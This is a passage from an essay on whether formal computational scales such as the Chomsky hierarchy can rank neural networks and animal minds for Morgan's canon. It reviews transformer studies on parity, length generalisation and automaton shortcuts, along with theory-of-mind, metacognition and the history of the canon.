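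Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformer had trouble with longer strings because of the vectors that mark each symbol's position, since longer strings contain positions that did not appear in training. They tried five ways of marking positions and reported the best. In one analysis, the activity in the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

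They also suggested that more data and larger transformers would not be enough to reach higher levels of the hierarchy. But each transformer had to answer in a single pass, whereas later language models write out intermediate steps and can run programs. The table is therefore better read as a record of what these designs learned from short examples when they had to answer directly than as a guide to what current AI systems can do. Even then, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge, a failure shows only that training did not find suitable weights.

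### Recognition tests and newer benchmarks

The tasks in that experiment required networks to produce an output, such as a reversed string, whereas the Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the machines that can recognise them. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, argue that such results therefore concern a different and less well understood hierarchy. They trained transformers, plain recurrent networks and LSTMs to recognise 18 languages by accepting or rejecting strings. Each network had about 64,000 weights and was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested on strings of up to 500.

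The best scores rounded to 100% only on some of the regular languages and on majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s. On parity, the best of 40 transformers scored 60%, while both kinds of recurrent network reached 100%. Butoi and colleagues call these best scores "expressivity", but they come from trained networks. Some transformer weights do compute parity, so the 60% reflects training rather than what transformers can express.

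Other results changed with the form of the task. Recurrent networks had solved the ring task perfectly when they only had to output the final position. When the networks instead had to check a position written at the end of the string, all three designs reached only 93%, and they often accepted a wrong position. Transformers averaged 99% at checking whether the first and last symbols match, and plain recurrent networks averaged 60%, although the best run of each was perfect.

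A network can also score high on a language without learning it. One context-sensitive language consists of a string, a # sign and the same string again, as in 001#001. The best LSTM scored 95% on it, but a network could get about 92% just by checking that the # is in the middle. This check would accept all the members of the language, which are half the test, and reject nearly all the random strings, which are a quarter. The rest are members that the researchers altered, usually with a single edit. Adding or deleting a symbol moves the # off centre, so the check would miss only replacements.

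In *SymSeqBench*, Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2025) want to replace discrete classes with graded measures of sequence complexity. Their tools generate tasks mainly from regular grammars. A post by one of the developers, *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, reports that every architecture they have tested fails to generalise systematically even on tasks from these grammars, because the networks learn patterns tied to particular positions. The post gives no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores of recurrent networks on several regular languages.

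The main measure in these tools is topological entropy, which reflects how fast the number of permitted strings grows with their length. It does not capture what makes parity difficult. At any length, exactly half of all strings of 0s and 1s have an odd number of 1s, so the number of permitted strings doubles with each added symbol. The number also doubles under a grammar that permits every string, so the two grammars have the same topological entropy, even though the second is trivial to learn.

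*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (April 2026) presents a benchmark that gives language models tasks of increasing size from each level of the hierarchy, to find the size at which each model begins to fail. Measuring the sizes a model can handle on each task is more realistic than assigning it a class that assumes strings of unlimited length.

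### Why training misses parity

A transformer can compute parity in two stages. Attention averages the bits to get the share of 1s, and later calculations turn this share into "odd" or "even". David Chiang and Peter Cholak built such a transformer by hand in 2022, but could not produce one by training. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this difficulty to how much the answer depends on each bit.

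The *sensitivity* of a yes-or-no function f on a string x is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Averaging over all strings of n bits gives the function's average sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s(x,f)$$

For the majority of three bits, the sensitivity is 0 at 000 and 111, because flipping one bit never changes the majority. It is 2 at each of the other six strings, such as 001, because flipping either of the two matching bits changes the majority. The average over all eight strings is 12/8, or 1.5. The parity of three bits has sensitivity 3 at every string, because every flip changes the answer.

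| Function | 3 bits | 101 bits | 1,001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | About 8 | About 25 |
| Parity | 3 | 101 | 1,001 |

High sensitivity is hard to achieve by averaging, because flipping one bit in a long string changes the average only slightly. In a string of 101 bits, the share of 1s is 0.495 if there are fifty of them and 0.505 if there are fifty-one. The transformer has to turn this small difference into opposite answers, and do the same for every other neighbouring pair of counts. With 1,001 bits the difference is 0.001. A transformer can magnify it with large weights or with layer normalisation, which enlarges small differences when a vector's entries are close together.

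Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity the magnification must keep growing as strings get longer, and that this makes the solution fragile. Once the strings are long enough, even a tiny change to all the weights in a random direction will spoil many of the answers. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points among weights that do not. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to land exactly on such a point. Weights that are only close to one may still work on 40-bit strings but fail on 500-bit strings.

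Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights affected the output. The effect grew steadily with length for parity, but was far smaller and hardly grew for majority and the first bit. In another experiment, they generated random functions of ten bits and gave a transformer the answers for 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Its outputs across all the strings had a lower average sensitivity than the true function, meaning that flipping a single bit changed the output less often.

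A chain of thought removes the difficulty. If the transformer writes the running parity after each bit, every new token depends only on the previous token and the next bit. Sensitivity per step then stays low however long the string is, and the weights stayed robust in tests with strings of around 300 bits.

The proofs cover transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas in language models each position can attend only to earlier ones. The proofs also describe the neighbourhood of a solution, but not how training moves through it. The theory was originally limited to single-valued outputs, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) mentions that Vasudeva and collaborators extended it beyond functions of bits. They found that networks with lower sensitivity tended to be more robust and to have weights that tolerate small changes.

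### Procedures that carry over to longer strings

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to predict which tasks a transformer will still solve on strings longer than those in training. Their prediction uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count the symbols seen so far, add, subtract and compare counts, look at nearby symbols, and distinguish positions by a repeating pattern such as odd and even.

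These operations are enough to recognize $A^nB^nC^n$, since a program can use running counts to check the letters' order and totals.

No C-RASP program computes parity. Roughly speaking, a program makes a fixed number of comparisons, but checking whether a total is odd takes more comparisons as the range of possible totals grows. C-RASP also can't recognize the language of strings made of a, b and a filler letter e in which the last non-filler letter is b. An automaton needs only two states to recognize this language, but the last a or b may be any distance back, and C-RASP gives special access only to nearby positions.

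The theorem that connects these programs to learning assumes an ideal learner. For each maximum length n, the learner considers the transformers that are right on every string of up to half that length and picks one close to the simplest. Simplicity depends on the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and how much attention links distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for every large enough n the chosen transformer is right on all strings up to length n. This is because only finitely many procedures are as simple as the program, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the examples include all of those lengths, only correct procedures remain.

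In practice, transformers are trained on a sample of strings, with no search for the simplest transformer, and the theorem does not specify how long the examples must be. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction by training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and measuring their accuracy on strings of 101 to 150. They used 17 regular languages and eight tasks such as copying and addition. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers found programs, but failed on the other four, for which they proved that no program exists. Whether a program existed predicted the results better than circuit classes or the usual divisions within the regular languages did.

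This work orders languages differently from the Chomsky hierarchy. A transformer can be expected to extend the context-sensitive language $A^nB^nC^n$ to longer strings, but not a two-state regular language. Generalization to longer strings also depends on how the network is trained. The pattern 0101… has an easy C-RASP program, which checks that no two adjacent symbols match and that the string starts with 0 and ends with 1. Yet Butoi and colleagues' best transformer scored only 86% on it. They used a fixed formula to encode positions and trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols. Huang and colleagues had the network learn encodings for up to 150 positions and started each string at a random position, so every position occurred in training.

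### Right answers by another route

A network may succeed at a task without carrying out the procedure that defines the task's class. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied transformers that had to give an automaton's state after every symbol. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than the string has symbols, so it cannot use a separate layer for each symbol. The paper calls a solution a *shortcut* if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the string's length.

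A shortcut always exists, because layers can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, as in the shell game. Many automata have a better shortcut that uses the same number of layers for strings of any length. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that automata break down into simple parts, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. Unless an automaton contains something as complicated as the five-object game, its parts are counters that return to zero and memory cells that can be reset. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind of part.

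A shortcut can work quite differently from the automaton it replaces. Suppose someone walks left and right along a corridor and stays put when they bump into a wall. An automaton would track the walker's position through every move. A transformer can find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up the moves since then, which takes only two layers. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in a trained network that picked out the walls this way.

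In one experiment, transformers with up to 16 layers were trained on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the five-object game, the best run was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The networks could not have achieved this by memorising sequences, since training covered at most a million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible sequences.

The shortcuts failed on strings unlike those in training. For parity, half the bits in training were 1s on average, so a string of 100 bits almost always contained between 35 and 65 of them. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s but not the length, accuracy fell, and the errors occurred on totals that had been rare in training. This suggests that the network was counting the 1s and recalling whether that total was odd. It might fail on a string with five 1s and ninety-five 0s, which would be no harder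 than any other for a system that updates its record bit by bit. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. LSTMs made no errors in either test, and neither did transformers that had learned to write out each state and attend mainly to recent tokens.

This example is a problem for Morgan's canon. A psychologist who applied the canon using the Chomsky hierarchy as the scale, and saw perfect scores on strings of 100 bits, would infer a two-state automaton, the lowest process that fits. The network was apparently keeping a count, which takes more memory and would belong above the regular class if the count had no upper limit. This formally higher process also broke down sooner. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a network's failure on a regular language that it works below the regular level, or from its success that it works as an automaton does.

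Experimenters can still distinguish the two procedures by their errors. A step-by-step procedure that sometimes makes mistakes should do worse as strings get longer, whatever they contain. A procedure that counts the 1s and then recalls the answer for that total should fail on unusual totals, even in strings of familiar length. Tests that vary only the length mix up these two effects, because longer strings usually contain more 1s.

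### Which capacity a canon should rank

A canon for AI could use either expressive or learned capacity as its scale. The advantage of expressive capacity is that it can rule out some explanations with certainty. If no weights allow an architecture to do something, no training will, and any explanation that says the network does it is wrong. For example, a recurrent network whose state is too small to hold a random string cannot have copied that string from memory. Experiments cannot rule out an explanation as firmly, because another training run might succeed where the last one failed.

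But few such limits are strict enough to be useful. The TC0 bound allows a single pass to compute parity and to copy and add at any length, though trained transformers do not easily generalize any of these to longer inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention that theorists can tighten such results by limiting how much a small change in the input may affect the output, but leave these conditions out of their survey. Expressive capacity is also a property of the architecture, so a network has the same rank before and after training.

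The canon is a rule for explaining what a particular system did, and the system could only have used processes that it has. This is a strong argument for ranking networks by their learned capacity. If training never gave a transformer the weights for computing parity, the existence of such weights makes no difference to its behaviour. On this ranking, an untrained network would be near the bottom, as one would expect.

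Learned capacity is harder to establish, because researchers must estimate it from a finite number of tests. It also varies with the amount of training, which matters in comparisons with people. Alamia and colleagues trained networks on 500 strings from each of four grammars, about as many as their human participants had seen. Recurrent networks came closer to human accuracy than feed-forward ones on all four grammars. The researchers had chosen the settings that brought each design closest to the human scores, so the result shows only which design can be made to resemble people more closely with such adjustment.

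Linguists face a similar choice when they study speakers. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction without referring to knowledge, so that it can apply to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

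Competence in this sense is closer to what a network has learned than to what it can express, since ideal conditions do not include different weights. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers readily doubt whether a language model's success shows competence but seldom ask whether its failure might have a cause other than a lack of competence. They call this neglect *auxiliary oversight*. In one of their examples, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank gave models pairs of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better English. The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question also required making judgements about grammar, which is a separate skill.

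This defence could excuse any failure, so it needs independent evidence. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly. One can test this explanation by giving a model a counting tool, because if the model then solves the analogies, counting was the obstacle.

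A limit on computation can also hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run the same layers over its internal state as many times as the user chooses. The model had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", with no change to its weights.

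If a transformer fails at parity in one pass but succeeds when the user asks it to write out its steps, it already had the rule for updating the record and lacked only the steps in which to apply it repeatedly. The transformers that Liu and colleagues taught to write out their steps, however, acquired the method through further training. A fair test of competence can therefore change the prompt or the number of steps, but not the weights.

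Millière and Rathkopf describe the opposite mistake, which they call *mechanistic chauvinism*: dismissing a model's method because people do not use it. In their view, an unfamiliar general method would count as competence at addition, but a giant table of memorised sums would not. By this standard the corridor shortcut is acceptable, because finding the last wall works for any walk. The parity shortcut is partly a general method and partly a table, because the network can count in general but has memorised which totals are odd.

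A network can also contain a complete general method and still give wrong answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks first memorised the training examples, then gradually developed a procedure that works for all numbers. For a while both were active, and the memorised answers interfered with the general procedure on new problems until further training removed them. The researchers found this by analysing the networks' internal calculations. A ranking based on test scores from that period would have placed the networks too low.

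## Reasoning, mind-reading and self-monitoring on the formal scales

Even a researcher who knew exactly what a network had learned could not apply Morgan's canon to it unless the formal order agreed with the psychological one. Morgan put reason above learning from experience. Later psychologists have also put *theory of mind* (reasoning about what others believe and want) and *metacognition* (monitoring one's own thoughts and memories) near the top. Each of these can be written as a small machine, which often belongs to the same formal class as a machine for a lower process that produces the same behaviour.

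### Two dogs at a gate

Suppose every garden gate opens when its bar is moved in one direction, either up, down or sideways. One dog learns by trial and error. Its automaton has three states, one for each movement the dog might try next. The dog switches to the next state if a movement fails and stays in the same state if the gate opens. At a gate whose bar lifts, the dog makes at most two mistakes and then lifts the bar every time.

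A second dog understands latches. It sees which way the bar can move and moves it that way. The right movement depends only on what the dog sees at that moment, so its automaton needs just one state.

| Gate | Trial-and-error dog, used to a lifting bar | Dog that understands latches |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar one | Lifts | Lifts |
| Bar moves down | Lifts, then presses down | Presses down |
| Bar moves sideways | Lifts, presses down, then slides | Slides |

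The two dogs behave identically at the familiar gate, but they would behave differently with either of the new latches. Both are finite-state automata, and a shallow circuit could compute either one's choices. They differ in which features of the gate determine their movement, and a formal class does not specify those features.

Ranking the dogs by their number of states puts them in the wrong order. The first dog could learn a separate habit for each kind of latch it knows by sight. With ten kinds, it would need $3^{10}$, or 59,049, states to record which of three movements to try on each, while the dog that understands latches would still need only one state.

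One could object that the second dog has a better reflex and understands nothing. *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (Clatterbuck, 2018) reduces Morgan's distinction to whether an animal represents the relations between things or merely acts in accordance with them. Suppose, then, that the second dog has a model of the latch, in which it imagines moving the bar up, down and sideways until one movement works, and only then touches the gate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls animals that test their actions in this way Popperian creatures, after Karl Popper. Clatterbuck points out that Morgan thought this step required a wholly different kind of mind.

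The step is small in formal terms. The automaton goes through the same three movements as the trial-and-error dog's automaton, but checks them against the model instead of the gate. Nine states are enough, one for each combination of latch and imagined movement.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? An automaton that answers correctly has to record where the marble is, whether Sally is in the room, and where the marble was when she last saw it. Each record has two possible values, so eight states are enough.

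The last record could stand for Sally's belief, or just for the place where she last saw the marble if the automaton follows the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The automaton has the same states and transitions either way. As with the dogs, a new situation would distinguish the two. If Anne tells Sally by telephone that she has moved the marble, an observer who reasons about beliefs will expect Sally to look in the box, and one who uses the simpler rule will not. Curry (2023), in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, notes that the evidence that other primates attribute beliefs still has plausible alternative explanations of this kind.

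Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, studied theory of mind in general instead of a single task. Their model consists of possible worlds, with arrows that show which worlds each person considers possible. Sally believes the marble is in the basket if it is there in every world her arrows lead to. Following Anne's arrows and then Sally's shows whether Anne believes that Sally believes this. Events such as moving the marble or telling a lie change the worlds and the arrows.

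Working out people's beliefs after a series of events is provably complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. PSPACE contains P, and most theorists believe it is larger. A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only the problems in P, so it probably cannot do all such reasoning. In this case, the formal scale gives a high rank to an ability that psychologists also class as higher cognition.

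Psychologists usually grade reasoning about other people's beliefs by its *order*. "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns" is second-order, and several studies found that people do much worse from about the fourth order, although later work has questioned this. Van de Pol and colleagues used a branch of complexity theory that examines which features of a problem make it hard. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general, but easy if nearly all of them lie on a circle. They proved that keeping the order low does not make belief reasoning easy in this way.

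The number of possible worlds helps to explain this. Each event that observers could interpret in two ways can double that number, so two worlds can become more than two million after twenty such events. An extra order of belief only adds another set of arrows to follow. A long, ambiguous story about who saw the marble can therefore require more computation than a short one about what Anne thinks Sally thinks Anne thinks.

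People's difficulty with higher orders must therefore have another cause. In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) developed a logic in which people can reason only up to a certain order, and used it to show how a listener deals with a lie too complicated for her to understand. They took the idea of such limits from behavioural research, since complexity theory does not provide it.

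The rank also depends on how a researcher describes the ability. The false-belief task with one marble requires only a finite automaton, the simplest kind, while the general problem of working out what others believe is probably outside P. A child who passes the test has shown only that they can solve the one-marble task.

### Knowing that one does not know

Psychologists test metacognition by letting an animal decline a question. In the usual method, which Voudouris describes in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, the animal has to make a risky choice about increasingly ambiguous stimuli. If it declines more often when they are ambiguous, it may be monitoring its own uncertainty. Explanations of this behavior based only on conditioning took several years to become prominent.

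Suppose an animal hears tones numbered from 1 to 9 and must call each one "low" or "high", with the border at 5, or decline to answer. It could learn from rewards that "low" works best for tones 1 to 3, "high" for 7 to 9, and declining for those in between. Another animal might first judge the tone, then assess how sure it is and decline if it is unsure. If tones near the border make it unsure, it too will decline on 4, 5 and 6. The same nine-entry table, listing a response for each tone, describes both animals. To tell them apart, an experimenter could switch to a new task, such as remembering a picture after a long delay. The second animal should decline when its memory is poor, without having to learn which delays are risky.

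Fitzpatrick quotes the psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote, who say that Morgan's canon puts the burden of proof on the metacognitive explanation, which they rank higher because it involves representing another representation. No self-inspection of the kind psychologists mean sets the upper formal classes apart from the lower ones. A stack machine checks whether its stack is empty, and a counter machine checks whether a counter has reached zero. Without the zero check, a counter machine is no longer Turing-complete, but nobody would call that check metacognition.

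Memory for past events offers more material for applying the formal scales. Voudouris discusses two computer models of food-hiding birds, published by Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner in 2023. In one model, the bird stores a list of memories of specific events and replays them before deciding where to hide more food. In the other, it only strengthens or weakens its preference for each hiding place. Brea and colleagues called the first process higher.

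The formal difference is in the same direction here, since the list grows with every occasion while the number of preferences stays fixed. Both models still accounted for the results of all 28 experiments the researchers considered, because real experiments are too short for unlimited growth to matter.

### High ranks for low faculties

An ability can also rank low on Morgan's scale but high on a formal one. Morgan's scale places perception well below reason, yet van de Pol and colleagues list NP-hard models of many mental abilities, including vision, reasoning and planning. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that they lie outside P. Some of these models, of reasoning as well as vision, may be NP-hard because they are too general and include cases that no person or animal could handle.

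In *The architecture of higher thought*, Weiskopf finds a similar problem with the types of process that psychologists call higher. Many researchers think that perception draws inferences formally equivalent to reasoning from evidence, so the form of a process cannot make it higher. He also mentions models in which language depended on a larger short-term memory for sequences, which he says does not seem especially "higher" in itself. This is awkward for the Chomsky hierarchy, because its levels differ only in memory.

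Weiskopf's own account of higher thought relies on concepts, which among other things let people classify objects in ways that perception does not. For example, people recognise a caterpillar and a butterfly as the same animal although they look different. A formal language takes its symbols as given, so a researcher who writes both insects as A has already done the part of the task that Weiskopf considers higher.

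### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a list of all sensible conversations of a certain length. A similar table can reproduce any behaviour that lasts for a limited time. It has a row for every possible sequence of situations, and each row gives the next action. For an animal that distinguishes ten situations and makes a hundred decisions, the last decision alone needs $10^{100}$ rows.

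Like any finite list, the table needs only a finite-state automaton or a circuit of small fixed depth, which puts it at the bottom of both formal scales. Yet it can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, whether a dog's afternoon or a mathematician's career. Clatterbuck writes that few behaviours, if any, could come only from a sophisticated process. On a formal scale, no finite behaviour requires one.

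Morgan's first version of the canon, from 1892, applied only if a lower process could "fairly" explain the behaviour. The word was missing from the 1894 version but returned in 1903. Curry emphasises it because a determined psychologist can give a behaviourist explanation of anything an animal does, and always accepting such explanations would end research on animal minds.

A table with $10^{100}$ rows is too large to be a fair explanation, but a smaller table in the same computational class can be one. Traditional logic recognises 256 forms of syllogism, of which 24 are valid, and medieval students memorised names for the valid ones. A student who identifies valid syllogisms may be using this list, but someone who handles new arguments of many other kinds probably is not.

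However, when we take size into account, the lower process is not always the better explanation. The dog that understood latches needed one state, while the dog with ten habits needed 59,049. Morgan similarly granted that reason is often the simpler explanation.

### Language and the word "therefore"

The best case for a match comes from the history of Morgan’s canon. Radick (2000) argues in *Morgan’s canon, Garner’s phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason* that Morgan originally based the canon on the Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller’s doctrine that reason requires language and that only humans have either. Romanes had claimed that a dog has a general idea of "good for eating". Morgan replied that a dog can recognise a particular biscuit as good to eat, but that only a creature with language can consider the quality apart from the biscuit.

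If this was the reason for the canon, evidence of language in apes would have undermined it. In 1892 the American naturalist Richard Garner set off for the Congo, planning to record the speech of gorillas and chimpanzees on a phonograph. The next year Morgan wrote that he might change his mind about animal reason by the end of the year. His 1894 book defended the canon on evolutionary grounds, without mentioning language. Radick attributes both changes to Garner's expedition. But Garner failed to get permission to take a phonograph, and a journalist later accused him of spending his time at a Catholic mission instead of among the apes.

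Morgan continued to connect language with reason. In 1900 he compared an animal's calls to separate bricks and language to a building, and said that even a couple of hundred bricks are not a building. The Chomsky hierarchy deals with this difference. A repertoire of separate calls is a finite list, while a grammar specifies how parts fit together, and higher classes allow more elaborate combinations. Researchers who test whether crows can nest brackets are looking for the beginnings of the structure that Morgan thought separate calls lacked.

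The match extends to reasoning. Morgan wrote in 1894 that only a being able to "focus the *therefore*" is rational. Arguments can be written as strings, with a symbol for "therefore" before the conclusion. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", the valid arguments form a recursively enumerable language, but Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can correctly determine, for every argument, whether it is valid. Reasoning in this general sense belongs to the top class, well above the grammar of any natural language.

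The match is only partial, though. A machine can print valid arguments one after another forever, which is enough to put it in the top class, without using any of them to decide anything. Müller also believed that the simplest roots of language were already concepts, and Morgan's dog lacked the single concept "good for eating". A hierarchy of grammars ranks ways of combining words, which is unrelated to what it takes to have a concept.

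Radick's history is also disputed. In *Building a science of animal minds*, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich find none of the earlier accounts, including Radick's, fully adequate, and think that the canon makes sense only as part of Morgan's programme of experiments. If they are right, a scale built from grammars reflects one of Morgan's concerns but not the main purpose of his canon.

### Reasons to prefer the lower process

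Even a scale that matched Morgan's perfectly would not justify his canon. Fitzpatrick distinguishes four rules that go by that name and rejects each as a guide to research. One is a complete ban on mental explanations, which assumes without evidence that only humans have minds. Another, which many psychologists endorse, is to accept the lowest explanation that fits the results. But results that fit two explanations equally well give no reason to accept either, and although this rule is meant to stop people crediting animals with too much, it makes them more likely to credit animals with too little.

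A milder rule tells researchers to withhold judgement on a higher explanation as long as a lower one is available. Fitzpatrick objects that it guards only against accepting higher explanations too readily, although psychologists have made the opposite mistake too, once accepting on thin evidence that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. He objects less to using the canon to remind students of past mistakes, but he would remind them of mistakes in both directions. He proposes replacing the canon with *evidentialism*, the rule that researchers should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, only when the evidence favours it over its rivals.

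Fitzpatrick also suspects that following the canon might have kept anyone from discovering the honeybee dance. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, he could have accepted a lower explanation, that bees simply follow the scent of returning foragers.

The philosopher Tobias Starzak generalised the objection. Mercado (2016) summarises his point in *Interpretations without justification*: an explanation is not better than others because of its position on a psychological scale. According to Voudouris, Starzak argues that we should compare how likely an animal is to have two abilities with how likely it is to have only the first. This is his answer to the reply that an animal is more likely to have one ability than to have that ability and a further one. Suppose that all of a hundred species can learn by association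 and seventy of them can also remember particular events. More species have the first ability than have both, but only thirty have the first alone.

Voudouris lists nine ways psychologists have defined a simpler process, such as one that is more widespread among animals, evolved earlier, uses less energy or needs less experience. These definitions often conflict. For instance, associative learning may be the most widespread process, but it needs a lot of experience. A formal scale removes this difficulty, because whether a language is regular has a single answer that anyone can check.

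Starzak's objection still applies. Because the classes are nested, an animal is at least as likely to be a stack machine as a finite-state automaton. This doesn't support the higher class, because researchers want to know whether the animal uses a stack, and nesting doesn't make that more or less likely.

A better argument for a formal preference concerns size. Only 64 two-state automata with a fixed starting state can read strings of As and Bs. The answers to twenty yes-or-no tests can form 1,048,576 patterns, and at most 64 of these fit such an automaton. If all patterns were equally likely, the chance of an accidental fit would be less than 1 in 16,000, so a fit is good evidence for a small automaton. But every pattern fits some finite-state automaton, so learning that one exists is no evidence. A small stack machine that fitted the results would be as well supported as a small finite-state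 one.

Computational class can still matter in particular cases. Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge sometimes favours a lower explanation. For example, a fruit fly's tiny brain probably cannot support metacognition. A proof that a certain network design cannot do something is the same kind of evidence, but more certain. Evidentialism allows for both without a general preference for lower processes.

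Mercado agrees that the canon leads to unjustified conclusions, but warns that evidence alone often can't settle the question, since the results of animal experiments usually fit several explanations. Researchers can more easily choose between explanations of a neural network's behavior, because they can run millions of tests, change the training or alter the network's internal activity. They therefore have less need of a rule for cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

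### How comparative psychologists use the canon

In 2025 Voudouris and three colleagues published a survey of 220 comparative psychologists. About half found Morgan's canon, or the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, useful for designing control experiments. The respondents did not seem to think that the canon draws a line between those two kinds of process, though philosophers often assume it does. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same issue, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past.

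An earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, found that over 70% of respondents thought the canon important for interpreting experiments. Their written comments showed that they interpreted it in different ways. Many warned against applying it blindly, and most of those who defended it were defending a related principle, such as parsimony. The result therefore does not show that respondents agreed about which processes are higher.

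Voudouris thinks researchers can use ideas of simplicity to come up with explanations but should not use them to choose between explanations. Curry defends the canon similarly, comparing it to a Quaker gun, a log made to look like a cannon so that an advancing army hesitates. A formal scale could work well as a source of alternative explanations. Someone who suspects that an animal uses a stack can list the small finite-state rules that would produce the same results, then look for a string that the stack and those rules would treat differently, as Rogers and Hauser did for $A^nB^n$.

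The 2021 survey recommended that researchers openly state their reasons for favouring a hypothesis, perhaps with formal models. For the two dogs, the useful part of such a model is its table of what each dog would do at a new gate. The experimenter can build that gate without first deciding which dog has the higher faculty.
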